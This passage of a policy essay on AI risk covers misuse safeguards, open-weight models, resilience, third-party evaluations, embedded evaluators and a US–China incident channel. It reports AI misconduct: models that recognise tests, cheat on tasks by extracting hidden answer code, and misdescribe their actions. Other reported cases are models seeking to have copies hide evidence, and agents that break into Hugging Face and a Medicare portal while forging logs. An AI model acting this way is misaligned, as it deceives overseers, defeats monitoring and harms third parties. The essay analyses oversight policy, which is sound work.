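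If the trial and the company are both roughly right, safeguards removed little biological risk in 2025 because the models gave novices little help, but safeguards remove more now. However, Anthropic worries most about teams with money and expertise, which are also the attackers best able to spend seven hours on a jailbreak. Such a team might not need a jailbreak if it could get a model without safeguards elsewhere.

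### When an unguarded model catches up

A company's filter protects only its own model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer has no accounts to ban and can't recall the copies.

Such a model can gain dangerous abilities in several ways. Another developer may train one as capable as a guarded model, and can do so with less work by distillation, which means training on the guarded model's answers. Somebody may also steal the guarded model's parameters. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues in a 2026 report on automated AI research that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state-backed groups from stealing parameters. It concludes that restricting closed American models reduces the risk only for a time.

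Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes strengthening safeguards by law. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or deter the release of any that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biology or two other areas. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft. These rules would make models with safeguards safer and keep those safeguards in place for longer, but they would not apply to a foreign company that publishes its models' parameters.

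Estimates of how long it takes for others to catch up vary. The UK institute's 2025 report put the gap between closed and open-weight models at four to eight months. IFP puts the lag of Chinese and open-weight models at about eight. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier has been rising by about 14 to 16 points a year, so at the short end of the range the sum is:

14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points, and 16 × 4/12 ≈ 5.3 points

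Every four months, society therefore has to prepare for attackers whose freely available tools are about five points better. That is more than the gap between the three leading companies' best models. An eight-month lag would give people twice as much warning, but they would still have to prepare for just as much each month, because that depends on the speed of progress.

Index points measure general ability, not danger. IFP estimates that AI hacking capabilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, they grow 1.7-fold in four months and threefold in eight. IFP expects Chinese organizations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. When IFP made this estimate, that left the United States around four months to prepare.

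Pace therefore matters even for misuse, though perhaps not only the pace of the leading developers, which people usually have in mind. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down while everyone else carried on, an unguarded model with Astra's abilities would arrive just as soon, except to the extent that other developers copy the leaders. The slowdown would delay abilities beyond Astra's, but only until another developer reached them. To reduce the workload for long, the slowdown would also have to cover developers who publish their models' parameters.

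### Hardening the targets

Opponents of a slowdown have a good reply, which is to use the warning time to build what IFP calls resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. IFP argues that better resilience would raise the level of danger at which slowing down becomes necessary. In Carlsmith's terms, it extends the safety range without affecting frontier capabilities.

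This works best in cybersecurity. If defenders get a powerful model months before attackers do, they can find and fix the flaws that attackers would have used. Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both rest on this idea, and OpenAI has a wider plan to give defensive tools to trusted people across society. Astra can help fix flaws as well as exploit them. In one of OpenAI's tests, it took 29 hours to break into a version of a widely used browser and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI then had it write patches for the flaws and reports describing them.

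Some evidence also suggests that hardening still works. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. However, OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so hardening does not guarantee protection.

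The difficulty is that fixing software takes a long time. IFP proposes a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code. It also proposes a project to rewrite the most important old code before 2030 in Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of errors. Those schedules are several times longer than the lag. Half-finished work would still help if it began with the flaws that matter most. Even then, a patch protects a hospital only after someone installs it, and many hospitals run old software.

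Biology is harder because, according to IFP, attackers mostly lack knowledge, including practical know-how from laboratory work, and AI can supply some of that. Defenders mostly lack physical things such as factories, equipment and better-ventilated buildings, which AI does much less to provide. Giving both sides the same model would therefore help attackers more.

Some biological defences work whatever model the attacker uses. DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, and screening their customers and orders can stop a person who already has good instructions. IFP wants Congress to require this screening. It also recommends spending $80 million a year to look for new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and clinics, which would detect an outbreak whether or not AI contributed to it. Reserves of respirators and equipment for cleaning indoor air would limit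 the damage. The monitoring and supplies are worth having even if they are only ever used against natural pandemics.

Better models can also weaken DNA screening. SecureBio tests whether a model can help someone get around it, and a version of Astra with its biological refusals removed set a new record on that test. It scored 0.728, just above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726, and SecureBio's reviewers were unsure whether the best answer would work in practice. So there is no sign that screening has stopped working. But screening rules that were adequate for last year's models will need regular revision, and how often depends on how quickly the models improve.

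### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument for relying on this kind of defence. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over a comparable period. They argue that after a method is invented, people still have to build products with it and organizations have to reorganize around those products, which takes decades, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, how fast frontier capabilities improve is a poor guide to how quickly the world changes.

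They argue that whether a model's output is harmful depends on context the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, because what makes the email harmful happens outside the conversation. They therefore compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can misuse. They would place the main defences downstream, where attacks land, such as email filters and browser protections against fraud, or secure software against hacking. They favour this kind of resilience over nonproliferation, their term for trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and leaves everyone dependent on the few companies that remain.

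OpenAI's own account of the threat supports this argument on hacking, since it describes attackers who combine individually permissible steps into a harmful operation. The argument is weaker in biology. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making a dangerous virus more transmissible, and a model can recognize the subject whoever is asking.

The AI Futures Project, which expects a much faster transformation, answered with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group's main objection is that AI spreads faster than older technologies did. Doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. The group also rejects the assumption that AI will stay close enough to human ability for familiar methods of control to keep working.

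Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about everything else, the point about slow adoption would have another weakness, because slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. A criminal group can start using a new open-weight model the day it appears, without a procurement process or a safety review, while the water company it attacks may need a year to replace its control software. If adoption takes decades for hospitals and utilities but days for attackers, faster progress in frontier models widens the gap between them.

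Whether downstream defence can keep up therefore depends on how long each defence takes to build. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users in weeks, well within a lag of four to eight months, so a slower frontier would add little protection there. Rewriting old code and fitting air-cleaning equipment in offices and schools both take years. Extra time before the next unguarded model would help a great deal with these slower defences if somebody used it to do the work.

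## Can shared evaluations lower loss-of-control risk without power to stop a model?

Loss-of-control risk comes from the model itself, whereas safeguards against misuse assume that the model does what its developer wants and that the danger comes from its users. Developers therefore need to know whether a model would act against them before they give it more freedom. The main capability-neutral way to find out is shared evaluation, in which companies, institutes or states share test methods or results with each other.

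Testing a model lowers risk only if the test detects the danger, people believe the result, someone decides to act, and the decision holds even when it becomes expensive. Suppose each of these happens four times out of five (an invented figure). Testing would then lead to effective action on about 41 of every 100 dangerous models, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41. Tests that detected every danger would raise the number only to 51.

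### What tests can detect

Casper and Mindermann note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. If a model behaves well in 3,000 test runs, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs. If customers run it a million times a day, it could still misbehave hundreds of times daily. That might be tolerable for an ordinary fault, but not for a loss of control that can't be reversed after it happens once.

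The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Some models can recognize a test and change their behaviour accordingly, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment. Testers can remove the clues that give a test away, but Casper and Mindermann say it is unclear how well future models will recognize even carefully designed tests. Testers can at least see when a model remarks on a test, but a model that noticed without writing anything down might look exactly like a well-behaved one.

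Models' abilities are also becoming hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts.

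| How METR treats cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

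Testing can be dangerous too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found models going beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Testers sometimes deliberately weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so they need strong containment during those tests.

### When less misbehaviour is bad news

Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. Monitorability is how well people or other programs can use this reasoning and the model's actions to tell what it is trying to do. METR praised OpenAI for not penalizing its models in training for what they write in the chain of thought. A model penalized for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway.

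METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's cheating was fairly open and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR reasoned that monitoring that catches cheating would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This is reasonable for a model that misbehaves carelessly, but a model would have a much stronger reason to hide power-seeking than a shortcut on a programming task. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

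METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. Suppose monitors catch 100 cases a month from one model and 20 from its successor. The successor may misbehave a fifth as often, or it may misbehave just as often while the monitors catch a fifth as large a share. To find out which, someone has to stage misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitors catch. This requires access to the company's internal systems, so testing a finished model just before release is not enough.

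### The evidence for loss of control itself

Published experiments do not settle how serious loss-of-control risk is. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory.

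They judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible":

- strategic deception, which had the most evidence behind it;
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model;
- goal misgeneralization, or learning a goal that matches the intended one only during training;
- self-preservation;
- persuasion;
- agency, the ability to plan and act independently.

Studies of autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running, had conflicting results. The evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, slightly favored a negative answer.

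Uuk and colleagues call a property "weakly plausible" when evidence supports it but comes from studies with serious weaknesses, so the label does not mean the property is unlikely. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which may be why their verdict on situational awareness fits poorly with Apollo's experience in 2026, when a model's awareness of being tested undermined the test.

None of the 19 studies scored well on realism. Tests of the most dangerous properties may never be realistic, because no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could survive there. A government that insisted on strong evidence of these properties before acting might get it only from an accident.

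### Why anyone should believe the results

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else and has the strongest motive to conclude that they are safe. Outsiders have less to gain from a good result, but they depend on the developer for access. When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight they could rely on.

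In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks and considers them essential for verifying any promise to slow down.

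Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its competitors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company gave the six researchers work laptops, office space, and tools similar to those its own risk assessment teams use. It also gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR can tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Most outside testers get less. SecureBio, for example, conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

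In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Six researchers who also have to design their own tests would leave a lot unread.

Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another problem. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. A nonprofit with its own funding has less to lose by publishing bad news, although it still needs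 the company to let it back in.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with four organizations. Zvi collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
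| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | A single run; the two sides have not settled the scope of a broader test of OpenAI's monitors |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

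Zvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell far short of Altman's promise. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a task Amodei had put first among an embedded evaluator's duties. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

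The narrow scope matters because the most valuable thing an outsider can find is a danger the company has not thought of. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who can examine only an agreed list of models and documents can check the company's reasoning about known dangers but is much less likely to discover a new one. The Apollo agreement does let assessors publish which questions they could not answer and how redactions affected their conclusions, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

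### A test that stopped a release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back.

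Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. An agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles may also try to get around a missing permission.

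This is a clear case of a test changing an expensive decision without any regulator, but it is weak evidence for shared evaluation because the reports credit OpenAI's internal tests. The decision also did little to limit capability. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it to behave better. Less than a month later, Epoch AI's index listed another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, just one point below GPT-6 Astra.

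If OpenAI trains the next version of a model on the failures its tests revealed, a better score could mean that the model has learned to stay within its limits, or only that it has learned to pass those tests. Outside evaluators with no power over the company can help distinguish the two by keeping some of their tests secret from the people who train the model. If the model improves as much on the secret tests as on the known ones, it is more likely to have learned to stay within its limits.

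### Tests that only informed

Other tests have produced useful information without leading to a clear decision. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons, while Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Each company learned about its own models from a competitor that worked differently. But customers were already using these models, and neither company had any say in what the other did next.

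*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents internally. The four rivals let the same outsider examine secrets they would not have shown each other, and they did not have to agree in advance on how to respond to a bad result.

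That exercise covered AI that companies use internally, where much of the loss-of-control risk lies. A model can have access to the company's code and computers, and to the training of its own successors, long before the public sees it.

### What a test is worth if nobody can stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that risk evaluation is worth much less without restraint. The strength of this objection depends on what else people can do with the result, as an example with invented numbers can show.

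Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, that tests catch 60% of the dangerous ones, and that a dangerous model in ordinary use has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If no one acts on the test results, the risk of catastrophe from each new model is 0.1 × 20% = 2%. The table below shows how the response to the results changes this risk, ignoring false alarms.

| Response when a test shows danger | Chance of catastrophe from a model that tests have caught | Overall risk from each new model |
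|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% |
| Restrictions and monitoring that work well | 10% | 1.4% |
| Restrictions and monitoring that barely work | 18% | 1.9% |
| Stopping the model | 0% | 0.8% |

A developer that never stops a model still gets half the benefit of stopping if restrictions halve the danger, but only a tenth if they reduce it by a tenth. The objection is therefore weak for models that people can still contain and strong for models that they can't. Testing without stopping should become less valuable as frontier models grow more capable, unless control techniques improve just as fast.

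In this example, even with the power to stop a model, a 0.8% risk remains because the tests miss 40% of dangerous models. Raising detection from 60% to 90% would cut that risk to 0.2%. If restrictions barely worked, the same improvement would only lower the risk from 1.88% to 1.82%. Better tests and the power to act on them therefore reduce risk much more in combination than separately.

There is good evidence that evaluation results can lead to fixes. After METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the two groups had not verified the patches and could publish only a broad summary.

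Evaluation results can also create public pressure. METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research added to calls for new regulation, according to Boise State Public Radio. In September, after a summer of incidents, six leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way to keep its commitments under the accord. On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates). So far the pressure has mostly led to more inspection, and none of these commitments lets an auditor stop a model.

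### Making a decision stick

A company can reverse a voluntary decision whenever it wants. Casper and Mindermann observe that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when models crossed existing risk thresholds or when regulations took effect. Changing a threshold can be sensible if the old one was badly chosen, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that is free to change it once a model reaches it.

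Amodei's June 2026 proposal would take the release decision away from the company by making testing mandatory and giving the government power to block or deter release. He bases the proposal on aircraft regulation. A government agency, or private testers that the government authorizes and inspects, would run the tests. They would cover four dangers: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. To prevent abuse, the government could act only on those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

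This would fix the weakest part of the voluntary system, which is that a company can ignore a bad result because its competitor is about to launch. But the power Amodei describes covers only deployment, so the developer could still use a blocked model internally. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

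Amodei's June proposal includes a power to block models, but only at deployment. The embedded evaluators he proposed in September would see training as it happens, but they would only verify and report. To cover loss of control properly, a law would have to connect the two, so that a serious finding by the evaluators could restrict internal use or halt a training run. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, Engadget reports.

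Lawmakers who require testing would also have to decide what counts as failing. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, a dangerous model could pass because it recognized the tests or because the tests missed something. Very few powerful models could pass today if developers instead had to prove safety, because, according to Casper and Mindermann, established methods can't give high-confidence assurances about worst-case risks. A law with that stricter rule would work much like a pause until evaluation science improved. The choice of who has to prove what could therefore matter more than the tests themselves for how fast frontier capabilities advance.

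### What states can share

Government institutes have already shared test results across borders. In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the results to its American counterpart under an agreement between them, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave both institutes early access to its o3 model in 2025. Two institutes can check each other's work and notice different things. But the United States and Britain are close allies, and the companies had agreed to the tests.

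If the US or China shared a full report on a model's hacking ability, the other could learn how strong the model was and perhaps how to attack with it. Sharing risk thresholds, the points at which a danger should trigger action, would reveal much less. Casper and Mindermann suggest that even competitors may gain from sharing carefully defined thresholds. For example, the two governments could agree that a model crosses one if it can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, without either disclosing how close its own models are.

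They could also share methods. A technique for hiding the signs of a test from a model, or for catching an agent that deletes its own logs, would help the other side supervise its AI without adding much to what that AI can do. Sharing the tests themselves is riskier, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them, and a realistic test of hacking may contain working attacks.

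Casper and Mindermann describe a possible way around this, in which the evaluator never gets direct access to the model's parameters and the developer never learns exactly which tests the evaluator ran. Researchers largely agree that such systems are possible, but someone still has to engineer them. Two rival states would each also want proof that the other had submitted its real frontier model, with its full abilities switched on, rather than a weaker or better-behaved substitute. Hardware that can prove what is running on a chip without revealing anything else might eventually provide that proof.

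The evaluators would also need protection. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An institute holding detailed results on both American and Chinese models would be a far more tempting target.

For now, the two countries could most realistically exchange thresholds and methods. Exchanging either could help each country's developers notice a model that deceives them. But neither government would learn whether the other had run the tests, what the results were, or whether anyone had acted on a bad one.

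## What can incident reporting and a US–China channel prevent?

A company can keep a bad test result private, but if its AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may notice and may be in another country. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, including such break-ins. This measure does not require slowing AI capabilities.

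### What the two governments agreed

The agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and the official texts devote only a few sentences to it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and the State Council, China's cabinet. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The State Council said it would take place in November, as did *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

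What both texts leave out matters more than these differences. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House never says what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would exclude most of what goes wrong with AI. Berkowitz (2026) says in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

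In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about "serious incidents" and a dialogue meant to prevent misunderstandings between the US and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange testing practices. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

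Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, disagreed about what would trigger use of a US–China channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause major physical damage or economic losses, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings and more false alarms. Chan's would not require either country to notify the other if an agent spent weeks inside a government database without causing major damage or losses.

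Who runs the channel also matters. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the US–China trade talks, also chaired the first AI dialogue in September, and their staffs prepared the next round within the same trade framework, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They already know each other and meet often, which helps. But a trade dispute could also disrupt the AI channel, and neither man's staff monitors computer networks. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, recommends quickly notifying both countries' leaders of any incident involving nuclear command systems.

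### What November produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

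Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on AI would be good. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

The AI dialogue was a separate meeting, which UDN said the two sides had set for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December, so it is uncertain whether the meeting took place and, if it did, whether it settled who would run the channel.

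The two militaries have made more visible progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and unsafe encounters between their forces in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was going slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

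### Three uses of a warning

A warning between governments can serve three purposes, and each has its own deadline.

| Purpose | When the warning must arrive | Catastrophic risk it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a live incident from spreading | Usually within hours | Loss of control that people can still reverse, and some large cyberattacks |
| Keep an accident from looking like an attack | Before the victim retaliates | War between rivals |
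| Help others avoid the same failure | Before they build or release something with the same flaw | Mainly loss of control, and some misuse |

To stop an incident, the country whose AI agents have escaped would tell the other which network addresses they use, which passwords they have stolen and which software flaw they exploit. Defenders could then block the addresses, cancel the passwords and fix the flaw. But describing an unfixed flaw to a rival also lets the rival use it in attacks. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but he thinks whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

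Preventing a misunderstanding takes less technical detail but more trust. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, AI agents from an American company's failed experiment break into a Chinese power company. Investigators in Beijing would see traffic from American servers and might reasonably suspect the American military. A message from Washington explaining the accident could stop China from striking back. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Beijing would have more reason to believe Washington if it also handed over the stolen passwords and shut the agents down while Chinese engineers watched.

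Learning from failures can take longer, and it applies even when the victim and the developer are in the same country. If one company's agents escape because its test environment has a badly configured gateway, every other developer should check its own. Reporting would do little about deliberate misuse, because attackers don't want to report anything. Companies can still tell each other how attackers got past their filters.

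### Two incidents and their dates

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a safety exercise, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to VOA, Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

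The other system affected was an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent reportedly got into it on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | August |
| Victim knew | By 16 July | By 10 September |
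| Days from break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 9 | 44 to 74 |
| Days from OpenAI's discovery to victim's knowledge | None, since the victim knew first | Up to 40 |

Even if both victims had been Chinese, a US–China channel that delivered every message within a minute would have contained neither break-in. Washington could have told Beijing about the first attack on 20 July at the earliest, a week after it ended. The second warning could have arrived in August instead of September, but the agent would still have had a head start of at least six weeks.

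Early detection usually matters more than the hotline's speed. For example, if an escaped program doubled its number of copies every 12 hours (an invented figure, and neither incident involved anything like this), there would be 64 copies after three days and about 262,000 after nine. Detecting the program on day three instead of day nine would therefore cut the number of copies about 4,000-fold. Speeding up the message between governments from a day to an hour would also help, but would cut the number only about fourfold.

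The channel could have done more to prevent a misunderstanding. For at least four days in July, the victim knew it was under attack, but the developer did not know its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington during those days whether the agents were American, and sent the evidence from the victim's computers. American companies could then have searched their records for a match. Letting governments use the channel to ask about attacks, as well as to admit responsibility for them, would therefore be faster than waiting for the developer to notice.

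It would also help explain motives that no outsider could guess. METR's August investigation concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. An intelligence agency that saw nearly 700 coordinated intruders forging logs would probably have suspected espionage first.

### The duty to report at home

Companies run most frontier AI, and governments can share only what they know. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Some reporting rules already exist, though legislators did not design them for a hotline.

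California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

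A 72-hour reporting rule would not have helped much with Hugging Face, which had already gone public when OpenAI discovered its own role. The rule could have brought Australia's warning forward by one to five weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. But the 72 hours start only when the company discovers the incident, so a law that rewards prompt reports but not good monitoring gives companies little reason to look for incidents and even a small reason to avoid looking.

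The definitions also leave gaps. Under the California act, most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a break-in during a cybersecurity exercise doesn't fit that description. Companies also send their reports to a state emergency office in Sacramento, while the Treasury secretary is negotiating the hotline.

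China requires faster reporting, but from the victims of an attack, whether or not AI carried it out. Since November 2025, its cybersecurity regulations have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents on their networks within an hour, and most other network operators within four. If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese utility, Beijing might therefore hear of it the same day. The developer would still have two weeks to file its report in California, and in that time Washington would be unable to explain the attack.

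An American law requiring developers to tell a federal office within a day or two about any unauthorized access by their AI agents would shorten that interval. The law would not limit capabilities, and it would probably do more to make the channel useful than another round of talks about the channel.

### What aviation learned from near misses

Aviation shows what incident reporting can achieve when people act on the reports. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

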